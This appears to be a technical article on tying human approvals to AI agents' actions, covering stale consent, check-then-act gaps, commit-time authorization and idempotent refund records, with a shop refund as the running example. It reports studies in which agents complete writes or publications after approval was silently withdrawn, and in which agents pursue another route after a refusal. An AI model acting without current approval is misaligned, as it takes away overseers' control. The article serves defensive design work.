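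An approval can also cover the files that determine what a command will do. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studies this in software deployments, where an approved file often loads instructions from other files. In one test, Hossen left the approved file alone but edited another file so that the deployment granted an extra permission. A check on only the approved file accepted the deployment, while a check on every file it was set to read rejected it.

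Someone still has to list those files correctly. In 62 runs, Hossen asked Codex CLI and Claude Code to list the files and compute the digest. The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 runs and listed all the necessary files in 59. Two of the three incomplete lists were for a cloud deployment and left out every file that described what to deploy. Hossen therefore recommends that the checking software compute the digest itself and take the list from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of what it reads.

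### From test runs to everyday use

Wang's rates apply only when the conditions for a mismatch are already present. In the commit test, the mismatch rate was 45% in a project with a hook that stages everything and an unstaged edit that the user wants to keep out. If one in 50 approved commits happened under those conditions, and agents behaved as they did in the test, about 0.9% of approved commits would include an unwanted file. Wang didn't measure how often the conditions occur, and says the rates don't predict how often mismatches happen in other environments.

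Even the 45% may not hold in another setup. Ten of the agents tried a narrower commit, which the fixed rule blocked. A live user could have approved it, though the hook might still have added the notes.

The runs were not fully independent either. All 138 valid runs loaded extra plugin instructions and a summary of an earlier session along with the job, so Wang treats the confidence intervals as nominal. The study is a working draft from September 2026 and covers one product with one model. Wang tried to repeat the tests on Codex CLI but found no approval step for individual calls in its scriptable mode.

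Hossen's work gives a better idea of how often one of the necessary conditions arises in practice. In the history of 20 public projects, 542 commits changed a file that the approved deployment, policy or other task would read. In 296 of these (55%), the approved file stayed the same. These were ordinary changes with no attacker involved. The share is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 36% to 71%, and Hossen chose projects that spread their instructions over several files.

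A one-off approval is at risk only if such a change arrives between the approval and the run, and Hossen didn't count how often that happened. But a standing approval tied only to the approved file would have stayed valid through all 296 changes. Tying it to every file the run reads would have required a new approval after about one commit in ten.

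## Checking the effect at the moment of execution

Project files aren't the only things that can change after an approval. A call also depends on records inside the service that carries it out, and those can change while the call stays the same, byte for byte. The shop could run into this in several ways:

| Approved call | What changes before it runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 on the customer's latest order | The customer orders a $60 rug | The shop refunds part of the rug instead of the lamp |
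| Refund $40 on charge ch_120, with no email setting | The payment service starts emailing customers by default | The customer gets an email that nobody approved |
| Email a discount code to the list "lamp buyers" | 300 people join the list | 300 more people get the code |
| Refund $40 on charge ch_120 | The supervisor withdraws the approval | The customer gets money that the shop had decided not to pay |

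A digest of the arguments would match in every row. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses the term *stale consent* for an approved call that commits a different effect because something it depends on has changed. The withdrawn approval is a slightly different problem, because the effect is the same and only the permission has gone.

### The gap between checking and using

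In an agent, the gap between check and use lasts from when the agent or the approver reads a fact until the service acts on it. In an early study of this gap, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. Each task had at least two tool calls. They judged that in 56 of these tasks, an earlier call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged.

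They then tried three remedies with an agent based on GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Combining two tools into one cut the average time between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three remedies, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average time between check and use fell by 95%.

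These figures count opportunities for a harmful change, not how often one happens. Fusing tools also can't help when a person has to make a decision during the gap.

An agent that issues refunds by clicking through a web page has the same problem, since a click may specify only a position on the screen. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. All ten acted on outdated data. For example, when told to pay no more than $600 for a ticket, they bought one whose price had risen from $500 to $700 while the model was processing the page. Seven also clicked the wrong element when the layout shifted. The other three avoided this mistake because they identified page elements directly instead of by screen position.

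Warning the model about page changes made no measurable difference. In one agent, a program that checked for changes just before each click prevented every failure in the test. This left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. Jiang and colleagues also note that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can stop the agent unnecessarily.

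### Rehearsing an action before approval

EffectGuard, the system in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, asks the person to approve an effect instead of a call. It works in three steps:

1. It rehearses the action without committing it, to find out what the call would do at that moment.
2. It shows the person this resolved effect and asks for approval.
3. Immediately before execution, it works out the effect again and goes ahead only if the approved effect covers the new one.

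For the discount email, the rehearsal might produce a list of 1,000 recipients. If 300 people join before the email goes out, the approved effect no longer covers the new one, so EffectGuard stops the email. If ten people leave instead, the email can go ahead.

The researchers tested EffectGuard on 1,377 valid proposals written by language models in four simulated settings, with four tool designs. Approving the tool, the session or the arguments let through an unsafe, broader effect in 7.8% of proposals (about 107), while EffectGuard let through none.

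Locking a snapshot, which ties the approval to the state when it was given, also prevented every unsafe effect. But it blocked harmless cases in which the effect had not grown, while EffectGuard blocked none of those.

Approval of resolved arguments, with "the latest order" replaced by an order number, worked well where it was possible, but it applied to only 49.0% of cases. It also failed when a fixed name pointed to something that could change, or when a default took effect later. For example, "lamp buyers" is an exact list name, but the people on the list can change after approval. A developer could pass the 1,000 addresses instead of the list name, but only if the email tool accepts them.

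Tools that accept changeable references led to substantially more stale consent than tools that require concrete values. A refund tool that accepts only a charge number therefore removes one source of error before anybody builds an approval system.

The 7.8% depends on the tools and changes used in the test, so it isn't an estimate for deployed agents. EffectGuard's rule also assumes that a narrower effect is acceptable. That is reasonable for a discount code, but if the shop were recalling a dangerous lamp, an email that reached fewer buyers would be worse.

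Coding agents allow a more complete rehearsal. CAPER, described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment for running programs. It then runs the proposed command in the container, records what the command does and holds back its output. An approver sees a report of the consequences. If the approver accepts them, CAPER keeps the resulting state instead of running the command again, which could produce a different result. If the approver rejects them, CAPER restores the snapshot.

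This works only for effects inside the container. CAPER can't undo an email or a payment, so it disables outgoing network access and reports any attempted connection. If the agent tried to refund $40, the approver would see an attempt to contact the payment service, but not what the service would have done. Only the payment service can show that, by previewing the refund without issuing it.

Even after a good rehearsal, something can change between the last check and the commit. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this with a program that read a database record, checked it and then wrote to it in a separate step. When they forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of all attempts in the test ended in an unsafe write, the same rate as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the rate was at most 0.2%.

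A late check by the harness prevents most accidents. It doesn't stop an attacker who can time a change, and it can't catch a change made while the request is in transit, because only the service can check at the moment of commit.

### One complete justification

*Commit-time authorization*, proposed by Santos-Grueiro, puts the check there. The service may commit an effect only if at least one complete and current justification covers that exact effect. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

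| Evidence | What it would establish for the $40 refund |
|---|---|
| Grant | The supervisor's approval of this exact refund is still in force |
| Premise | The return record is the version that the supervisor approved |
| Dependency | The warehouse has finished checking the broken lamp |
| Binding | The request has the approved charge, amount and operation |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the run that is sending the request |

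Every policy requires a grant and a binding. The developer decides which of the other three an action needs. Each piece of evidence comes from the system responsible for it, such as the approval service or the returns system, and the agent can't create or alter it.

All the evidence must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a support ticket. Somebody gives approval 3 for version 7 of the ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still in force, but it applies to version 7, so no approval in force covers version 8.

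A program that checks each item separately could find a live approval (number 3) and a statement that version 8 is current (from number 4). Both are genuine, yet no live approval covers the change at version 8. The two rules differ in this way:

```
Commit-time authorization:
    one justification passes every check

Separate checks:
    every check passes for some justification
```

In the shop, version 8 might record that the customer has already received a replacement lamp. Combining the two approvals would then pay $40 to a customer who already has a working lamp. To prevent this, each piece of evidence specifies which justification it belongs to. This kind of mix-up appears only in constructed cases, not in the 17 advisories Santos-Grueiro reviewed, so how often it occurs in real products is unknown.

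The rule also avoids some unnecessary refusals. If one supervisor withdraws an approval but another has approved the same refund, the second approval is enough, provided it is complete by itself.

COMMITGATE, the program that implements the rule, checks for a valid justification before the request reaches the service. The service then checks again in the same indivisible step as the write. It could do this by locking the record or by making the write conditional on the approval and the record's version. If the supervisor withdraws the approval between the two checks, the service refuses the refund.

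Checking the approval at the moment of payment is harder when one company runs the approval system and another runs the payment service, because the payment service can't lock the other company's records. In that case, the approval system issues a short-lived, single-use *reservation* for the exact refund, and the payment service uses it up in the same step that makes the payment.

A reservation can remain valid after its approval is withdrawn. If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each system's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the payment service may accept it up to *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after it was issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, a withdrawn refund could still go through up to 10.2 seconds after the reservation was issued. A shorter reservation reduces this risk but expires more often before the service can use it.

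Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If every write passes through a service that checks and commits in one step, every effect has a complete justification when it is committed. A reservation works only once and only for its exact effect. The proofs assume honest evidence and a policy that lists every relevant fact, and they cover a model of the design, not its implementation. Lean also checked counterexamples in which an unauthorized effect goes through because a write bypasses the service or the policy omits a relevant fact.

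### How agents respond to a withdrawn approval

If an agent knew that an approval had gone, it might stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 simulated tasks. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each run, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The agent received no signal, a factual notice, or access to a tool for checking the status. The table counts runs that completed the task through an unauthorized effect, on a service with no protection:

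| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some requests under a cybersecurity policy.

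The high figures without a signal are partly inevitable, because the agent had no way to discover the change in 22 of the 36 planned runs. In the other 14, the ordinary reading tools could reveal the change, but the four models with a full set of runs each still completed between 8 and 13 of them without authority.

A notice helped every model. Most of Qwen's remaining failures occurred because it sent the write together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool was less reliable because only GPT-5.6 Sol used it consistently, in 34 of 36 runs. A harness should report a withdrawal to the agent instead of waiting for the agent to call the status tool.

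The service needs its own check even if the agent receives notices, because an approval can disappear after the agent last looks. LangChain's approval software, for example, shows the state when the model requests a write, accepts an approval later, and then runs the write without checking the state again. The model gets no turn in between, so even a careful model can't react to a change.

In 23 runs that reached such a change, ordinary LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorized writes. With COMMITGATE and a protected service, no unauthorized writes went through. After a refusal, the four larger models always read the current state first, and all 19 of their later writes had valid approval.

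In trials of a longer job, the open-source coding agent OpenHands had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production. When Santos-Grueiro silently withdrew approval for production, a service that checked only the code's version accepted all 12 publications by GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models. The code passed its tests each time, so the work looked successful.

The protected service accepted all 12 authorized publications by these models and none of the unauthorized ones. After a refusal, the agents published to a separately approved test site in 11 runs and stopped in one. The instructions had named that site as a fallback, so the result shows that agents can use an authorized alternative when they have one. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about refusals.

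COMMITGATE added little delay. It took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The complete process, including the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and COMMITGATE accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average. Getting every service to perform the final check is a bigger obstacle than the delay.

### The cost of refusing harmless changes

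To be safe, a service can refuse a refund whenever anything has changed since the approval, but this also blocks valid refunds, such as when a colleague has only added a note to the order. Zheng, Long and colleagues compared several rules using 16 kinds of database operation, such as cancelling a job or deleting a file. For each rule, they ran 1,600 trials with a harmless change and 1,600 with a change that made the action unsafe.

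| What must stay the same | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the database | 100% | 0 |
| The version of the affected record | 80% | 0 |
| Only the facts that make the action safe | 0% | 0 |

In a busier test, sixteen programs each changed records twenty times a second, and 70% of those changes were harmless. Agents safely completed 77.8% of their attempts when the database checked only the relevant facts, 33.5% when it checked the record's version, and 3.5% when it checked for any change.

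Checking only the relevant facts works if someone has listed them all. In tests of five hazards outside the list, the narrow rule allowed all five. The two broader rules caught three and missed the other two because the important change was in a different table. A refund check could fail in the same way if it covered the charge but not a daily refund budget stored elsewhere.

Adding the missing fact to a check may not be enough. In one case, an agent was about to delete a file when another program began to use it. A check for other programs using the file still missed this when the two operations overlapped. The check worked only when both programs had to lock the file's record first.

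Version checks also block an approved action when another approved action has changed the record it depends on. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain trial, all five models sent two writes together after approval at version 7. The first moved the record to version 8, so the protected service rejected the second. The refunds for two broken lamps could conflict in the same way if both approvals specified the same version of the charge. A narrower condition, such as "the shop has not yet refunded return R2", would allow the second refund.

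The harness should record the version itself. When models supplied the version number, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. The rate was 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that often wrote the wrong number. If the wrong number happened to match the new version, the database accepted a change based on old facts. When the harness recorded the versions, no unsafe writes got through.

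Explaining a refusal clearly also makes another bad request less likely. When four small models were told only that the version had changed, and could read a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe write in 48.2% of cases. This fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. "Return R1 is already refunded" is therefore a much better reply than "version conflict".

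### Choosing what an approval should cover

An approval of exact arguments asks nothing of the service, because the harness can do the comparison alone. An approval of an effect needs more help:

| What the approval covers | What the service must provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments | Nothing | Misses changes behind the arguments |
| Arguments and a record's version | A write that fails if the version has changed | Blocks harmless changes |
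| Arguments and named conditions | A write that checks those conditions in the same step | Misses any condition that nobody listed |
| The rehearsed effect | A preview and a final check in the same step as the write | Impossible without a preview |

Checking the exact arguments is still necessary. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested 4,403 cases in which the action, the permission or the surrounding facts had changed after approval. Checking only the action allowed 60.5% of them, and checking only the permission and surrounding facts allowed 39.0%. Checking both allowed none of them and accepted all 5,899 valid cases.

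The percentages depend on the mix of changes in the test. In a wider set of 2,560 attacks written by other researchers, the combined check allowed 25%, because some of the attacks involved facts it didn't cover.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) ties the user's consent to the action, its arguments, the affected record, the record's version and the details shown to the user. This doesn't require rehearsing the action, but a harmless update to the record can still invalidate the consent.

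*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) points out that systems commonly stop checking authorization once they admit a request, though the provider's records can still change. Its design requires the provider to enforce the approved version or hold a lock. In simulation, the design blocked all 44 attacks and accepted all 44 matching legitimate requests. However, it can't add these controls to a provider that doesn't support them, and many services don't offer even a conditional write.

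*CONTINUITY* (2026) notes a similar limit in its own prototype, which keeps the check and the effect together in one computer's memory. A real provider would need its own transaction or a way to compensate for failures. Every route to the effect must also pass through the check. Even a perfect check in the refund tool won't stop an agent that can issue the refund through the payment company's website.

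For the $40 refund, a full rehearsal adds little. The tool can require the charge number and the email setting, which leaves few hidden details, and a conditional write can confirm that nobody has already refunded the lamp. The approval service still has to confirm that the supervisor hasn't changed their mind. Rehearsal is more valuable for an email to a changing list or a command that deletes every matching record, because the arguments show little about how many people or records the action will affect. If the service can't preview such an action, the harness can look up the current list, show it to the supervisor and limit the action to exactly those people. If the tool doesn't accept individual names, the supervisor can approve the list as it stands, but it may change before the email goes out.

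## Using one action record for retries and approvals

A shop that uses both idempotency keys and bound approvals can still pay the wrong amount if the two work separately. A key doesn't show that anyone approved the action, so an unapproved $400 refund with a key still goes out once. The shop can also pay an approved $40 refund twice if the network delivers the request twice, because approval alone doesn't block duplicates.

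Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that when agents share a budget, a key stops one service from carrying out the same request twice, but two requests with different keys can both use the same permission. They also warn that components that work correctly on their own can define a single action differently. Suppose the shop's approval software treats every refund attempt for return R1 as covered by the supervisor's decision, while the retry code creates a new key for each attempt. After two attempts, the approval software counts one approved refund, but the payment service has received two new keys and refunded the customer twice, for a total of $80.

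### One record for each action

The harness can avoid this by keeping one record for each intended action and using it for both checks:

```json
{"action": "A17", "return": "R1", "digest": "D1",
 "approval": "P1", "key": "K1",
 "state": "approved", "result": null}
```

The harness creates A17 when it prepares the refund for the broken lamp. D1 is the digest of the exact call, P1 points to the supervisor's approval of that digest, and K1 is the key sent with every attempt. After the supervisor decides, only the state and the result can change.

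| State | What it means | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The harness has fixed the call, but nobody has decided on it | Approved or refused |
| Approved | The supervisor has approved the digest, but the harness has sent nothing | Claimed or refused |
| Claimed | One process has used up the approval and may be sending the request | Committed, unknown or refused |
| Unknown | The refund may have gone through, or may still do so | Committed or refused |
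| Committed | The refund went through, and the record holds the result | Nothing |
| Refused | The refund has not gone through and cannot do so under this record | Nothing |

These states combine rules from several 2026 designs. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires a server to return a draft when a call isn't allowed to run automatically. The draft is much like a proposed action here. The protocol also maps each idempotency key to a single execution record.

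The link between A17 and D1 has to be permanent. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that seals each proposed database change in an *envelope*, together with the information and policy that the agent relied on. A trusted program gives the envelope an identifier and permanently records its digest, even if the change fails. A retry with the same identifier and digest gets the original receipt, but a retry with the same identifier and a different digest is rejected. Outside permissions for the change also include the envelope's digest, so an agent can't use them for anything else.

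If the harness reused A17 for a $60 refund after a failed attempt, the supervisor's approval P1, given to A17 at $40, would appear to cover the new amount.

He and Yu built their design on the PostgreSQL database and ran 28 test scenarios 100 times each. A retry after a lost reply recovered the original receipt without repeating the change, and the database rejected a reused identifier with an altered digest. The checks added 3.22 milliseconds on average.

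The paper reports that all 28 scenarios came out as specified, but one result contradicts its own rule. The system's looser mode accepted an order for 60 units when existing exposure was 45 and the limit was 80. The total of 105 exceeds the limit, and elsewhere the paper uses the same figures as an example of an order the system must reject. The error concerns rechecking orders after conditions change, not retries, but it is a reason to be cautious about the perfect score. The prototype also protects only changes in its own database, not payments at another company.

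One decision by the supervisor must also produce only one approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes CapLease, whose ledger allows only one approval record for each combination of action and confirmation. If the harness requests the record again after a restart, it gets the existing record and no additional permission. The repeated request must refer to the same confirmation; otherwise, one click could create two approvals.

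The harness can compute K1 from the record. Xu's harness makes each key by hashing the action's identifier with the digest of its content, so two identical lamp refunds get different keys. But if the harness let the model change A17's amount to $45, the key would change and the payment service would accept the request as new, so the harness must reject the changed digest before it computes a key.

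### Using up the approval before sending

If the harness waited for a reply before marking the approval as used, two processes could both send the refund in the meantime. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, describe a gateway between agents and business services that works in this order:

1. It compares the request with the signed approval.
2. It claims the approval in a shared store, so that no other process can use it.
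3. It obtains a credential for the service, which the agent never holds.
4. It checks that current policy still allows the action.
5. It sends the request.

A request for $60 fails the initial comparison, so it doesn't use up the approval for $40. In tests of the claim step, 6,560 attempts competed for 82 approvals, and exactly one succeeded for each approval. When 32 calls presented one approval at the same time, the simulated service made one change and the gateway refused the other 31.

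If a process crashes after claiming A17, the harness should treat the outcome as unknown unless it can prove that the request was never sent. KedgeFlow can't yet recover from such crashes by itself. He and Yu read the code and found five points where a crash could leave a gap, but they didn't run crash tests.

The harness should also save A17's result and its "committed" state in one transaction, just as a service should commit a key and its refund together. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a similar flaw in software that decides whether agents' calls may run and logs each decision. The software saves the log entry and completes the idempotency record in separate transactions, so a retry after a lost acknowledgement can log one call twice. The researchers found the flaw by reading the code. A database crash created the necessary conditions once in their runs, but they observed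 no duplicate.

If one database holds the approvals, keys and refunds, a single transaction can mark the approval and key as used and make the refund, as *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes. A shop that pays through another company can't do this, so its records need an "unknown" state for refunds whose outcome isn't confirmed.

### Why an unknown outcome keeps the approval spent

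KedgeFlow does not let developers restore an approval after a timeout so that the agent can try again. The approval remains used while the outcome is unknown, and another attempt needs a new approval even if the gateway later confirms that nothing happened. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for agents' permissions, has a similar rule that an approval remains used if the approved tool call fails.

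Zhu and Wang show what can go wrong without such a rule. In the shop's terms, suppose two agents share an $80 budget and agent B pays a $40 refund. Agent A requests another $40 refund but gets no reply. After a timeout, the budget software assumes agent A's refund failed and returns its $40 to the budget, and agent B spends that money on a third refund. Agent A's original request then goes through, which can happen however long the timeout is. Each step looked reasonable at the time, but the shop has paid $120 from an $80 budget.

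Zhu and Wang's solution gives uncertain money its own category. Apart from money that is moving between agents, the categories must always add up to the original budget:

```
available + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = budget
```

After agent A's timeout, the sum is 0 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 0 = 80, so agent B has nothing left to spend. The uncertain $40 counts as spent once the service confirms the refund. It becomes available again only if a lookup finds no refund and the service guarantees to reject the request if it arrives later. If the service gives neither the confirmation nor the guarantee, an administrator can write the money off.

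Zhu and Wang tested this with two local programs, one for the budget and one for the service. They killed processes nine times across ten cases, and a separate checker found no overspending. When they deliberately restored money after a timeout, the checker caught the error. The tests didn't involve a language model or cover budget transfers between separate databases.

A system can allow a retry under K1 even after the approval has been spent. KedgeFlow is stricter and never resends. In one test, the simulated service made a change and then returned an error, and the gateway refused the agent's second call even though the call had a new request number. The design relies on a later query to determine the outcome, but He and Yu tested this step only with scripted answers.

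Never resending is the right rule for a service that doesn't recognise repeats. But if the service enforces K1, resending the same refund under K1 continues the approved action and is safe for as long as the service keeps the key.

The harness must not send an equivalent refund as a new action while A17's status is unknown. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* extends this rule to an agent that switches routes, for example from the refund tool to the payment company's website. Once an action's key has been through a commit, even a new permission for the other route can't release the same action.

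### Decisions for the refund

The harness can use the record to decide what to do next. Each row below starts from A17, with key K1 and an approval for $40:

| Situation | What the harness does | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows "committed", but the agent lost the reply | Returns the stored result | No new approval |
| The outcome is unknown | Queries the service, or resends the same request under K1 | Stays spent |
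| The agent changes the amount or the payee | Settles A17, then creates a new action and key | Fresh approval |
| The shop owes a second $40 refund | Creates a new action and key | Fresh approval |
| The supervisor withdraws the approval before the refund commits | Refuses the refund | No longer valid |
| The service has deleted K1 | Finds out what happened before doing anything else | Stays spent |

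*AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) likewise keeps the same identifier for repeats of one intended effect and assigns a new one to each distinct effect. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), changing the target or value also cancels an approval.

If the agent asks to refund $45 while the outcome of A17 is unknown, the harness has to find out whether A17's $40 refund went through before it asks the supervisor. If it did, the new action is a refund of the missing $5, not $45.

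The supervisor's withdrawal of approval may arrive after the harness has sent the refund request, when KedgeFlow can no longer recall it. Unless the service itself checks the approval when it commits the refund, the outcome is unknown, and the harness should only query the request's status. Resending the request under K1 could issue the refund for the first time after the supervisor had withdrawn approval.

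If the service has deleted K1, and the harness confirms that no refund exists and that the original request can't arrive late, the harness should close A17 as refused, create a new action and ask the supervisor again.

Even with this record, the harness can treat a retry as a new refund. KedgeFlow doesn't detect two approvals for the same work, and leaves that check to the software that issues them. The supervisor is then the last person who can notice the duplicate, so the approval screen should list earlier actions for the same return, with their states.

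### Reversing a mistaken refund

If the customer does receive $80, the shop can try to take $40 back. Engineers call an action that offsets an earlier one *compensation*. Zhu and Wang argue that compensation doesn't undo a breach of authority. The shop exceeded its authority when it sent the extra refund, and the reversal may fail, cost money or leave other effects in place, such as an email to the customer. Zhu and Wang treat the reversal as a further effect that needs its own permission. KedgeFlow also requires separate authorization for it and evidence that the original effect happened. Taking back the $40 would therefore be a new action, A18, with its own digest, approval and key.

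A reversal can also disrupt work that depends on the original action. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that rejects a compensation if other actions still depend on what it would reverse. For example, it would block a refund that cancels a reservation when shipped items still rely on that reservation. The system also rejects a repair that only hides the evidence of a fault, so it would block an agent that tried to fix a duplicate refund by deleting its record.

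Repairs that a model proposes go through the same checks as any other action. In a small trial with four language models, the system accepted 24 of 40 proposals made partway through a task and rejected the rest. No accepted change broke the rules that developers had written, but the system would miss a dependency that nobody had listed.

A refund doesn't restore the original approval either. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe a case where a seller refunds the purchase of a credential but the credential still works. If the refund also restored the permission to buy, an agent could get a second working credential at no net cost.

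### When a service doesn't accept keys

If a service doesn't support idempotency keys, the harness can still keep A17, but the service won't recognise a repeated call. If the outcome of a call is unknown, the shop can query the service, wait, ask someone to investigate, or accept a stated risk.

A query confirms that the refund went through if it finds this particular refund. The harness should put "A17" in a description field if the service has one, because otherwise it may count a colleague's $40 refund as its own. KedgeFlow marks an unknown action as committed only when the service's record matches the specific attempt, not just the expected value.

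If the query finds nothing, a retry can still create a duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes this remaining window as small, but whether it is small depends on how often requests arrive late. Waiting closes the window only if the service has a known maximum delay. Asking a person helps only if they can see better records than the agent can, such as the payment company's internal records.

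Sometimes nobody can determine whether the original refund has gone through or still will. Let *p* be the chance that it has or will, *a* the amount, and *c* the cost to the shop of leaving a customer unpaid. Sending another refund has an expected cost of *pa* in excess payments, while holding back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. If *p* is 0.2, *a* is $40 and *c* is $15, sending costs $8 on average and holding back costs $12, so the shop would send another refund. The main weakness of this calculation is that few shops will know *p* with any accuracy.

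The supervisor should understand the risk before making that choice. The harness can create a new action and show a warning such as "The first $40 refund may still go through." A17 stays unknown, and its $40 still counts against the refund budget. For a large payment, the shop may prefer to leave the action unresolved. Zhu and Wang accept that some money may stay reserved forever when a service issues receipts but doesn't recognise repeats. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, their method can keep the shop's ledger consistent but can't establish what the service did.

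### The load on approvers

A joint record saves the supervisor some work because a retry of an approved action needs no new decision, though each changed amount does. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested several forms of bound approval on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo. The agents completed every task, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. At that rate, 200 tasks a day would mean 150 decisions. The approvers were simulated, so the test did not measure how carefully people would read the requests.

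Studies of real people are less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of the 238 requests in which an agent was exceeding its task. Participants who had written their own permission policies approved 133 of 199 such requests. This second group saw only the actions that their policies had left for them to decide, so the comparison doesn't show that writing a policy made them less careful.

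Attention may also fade with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code from AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The study concludes that declining scrutiny fits this pattern better than reviewers learning that the agents' work was good. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved actions that ran with automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information.

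*Approve What, Exactly?* found in a simulation of fatigue that fewer approval requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, although the best policy depended on how quickly the researchers assumed people would tire. The shop could let a standing rule cover small refunds within a daily budget and send the supervisor changed amounts, unresolved earlier attempts and large payments. It could also show both lamp refunds on one screen, as long as the harness still creates two actions and records an approval for each.

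The record should also include refusals. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several permission requests, and the agent continued with another approach. If the supervisor refuses A17 and the agent then proposes a $40 store credit for the same lamp, the harness should show the earlier refusal beside the new request.
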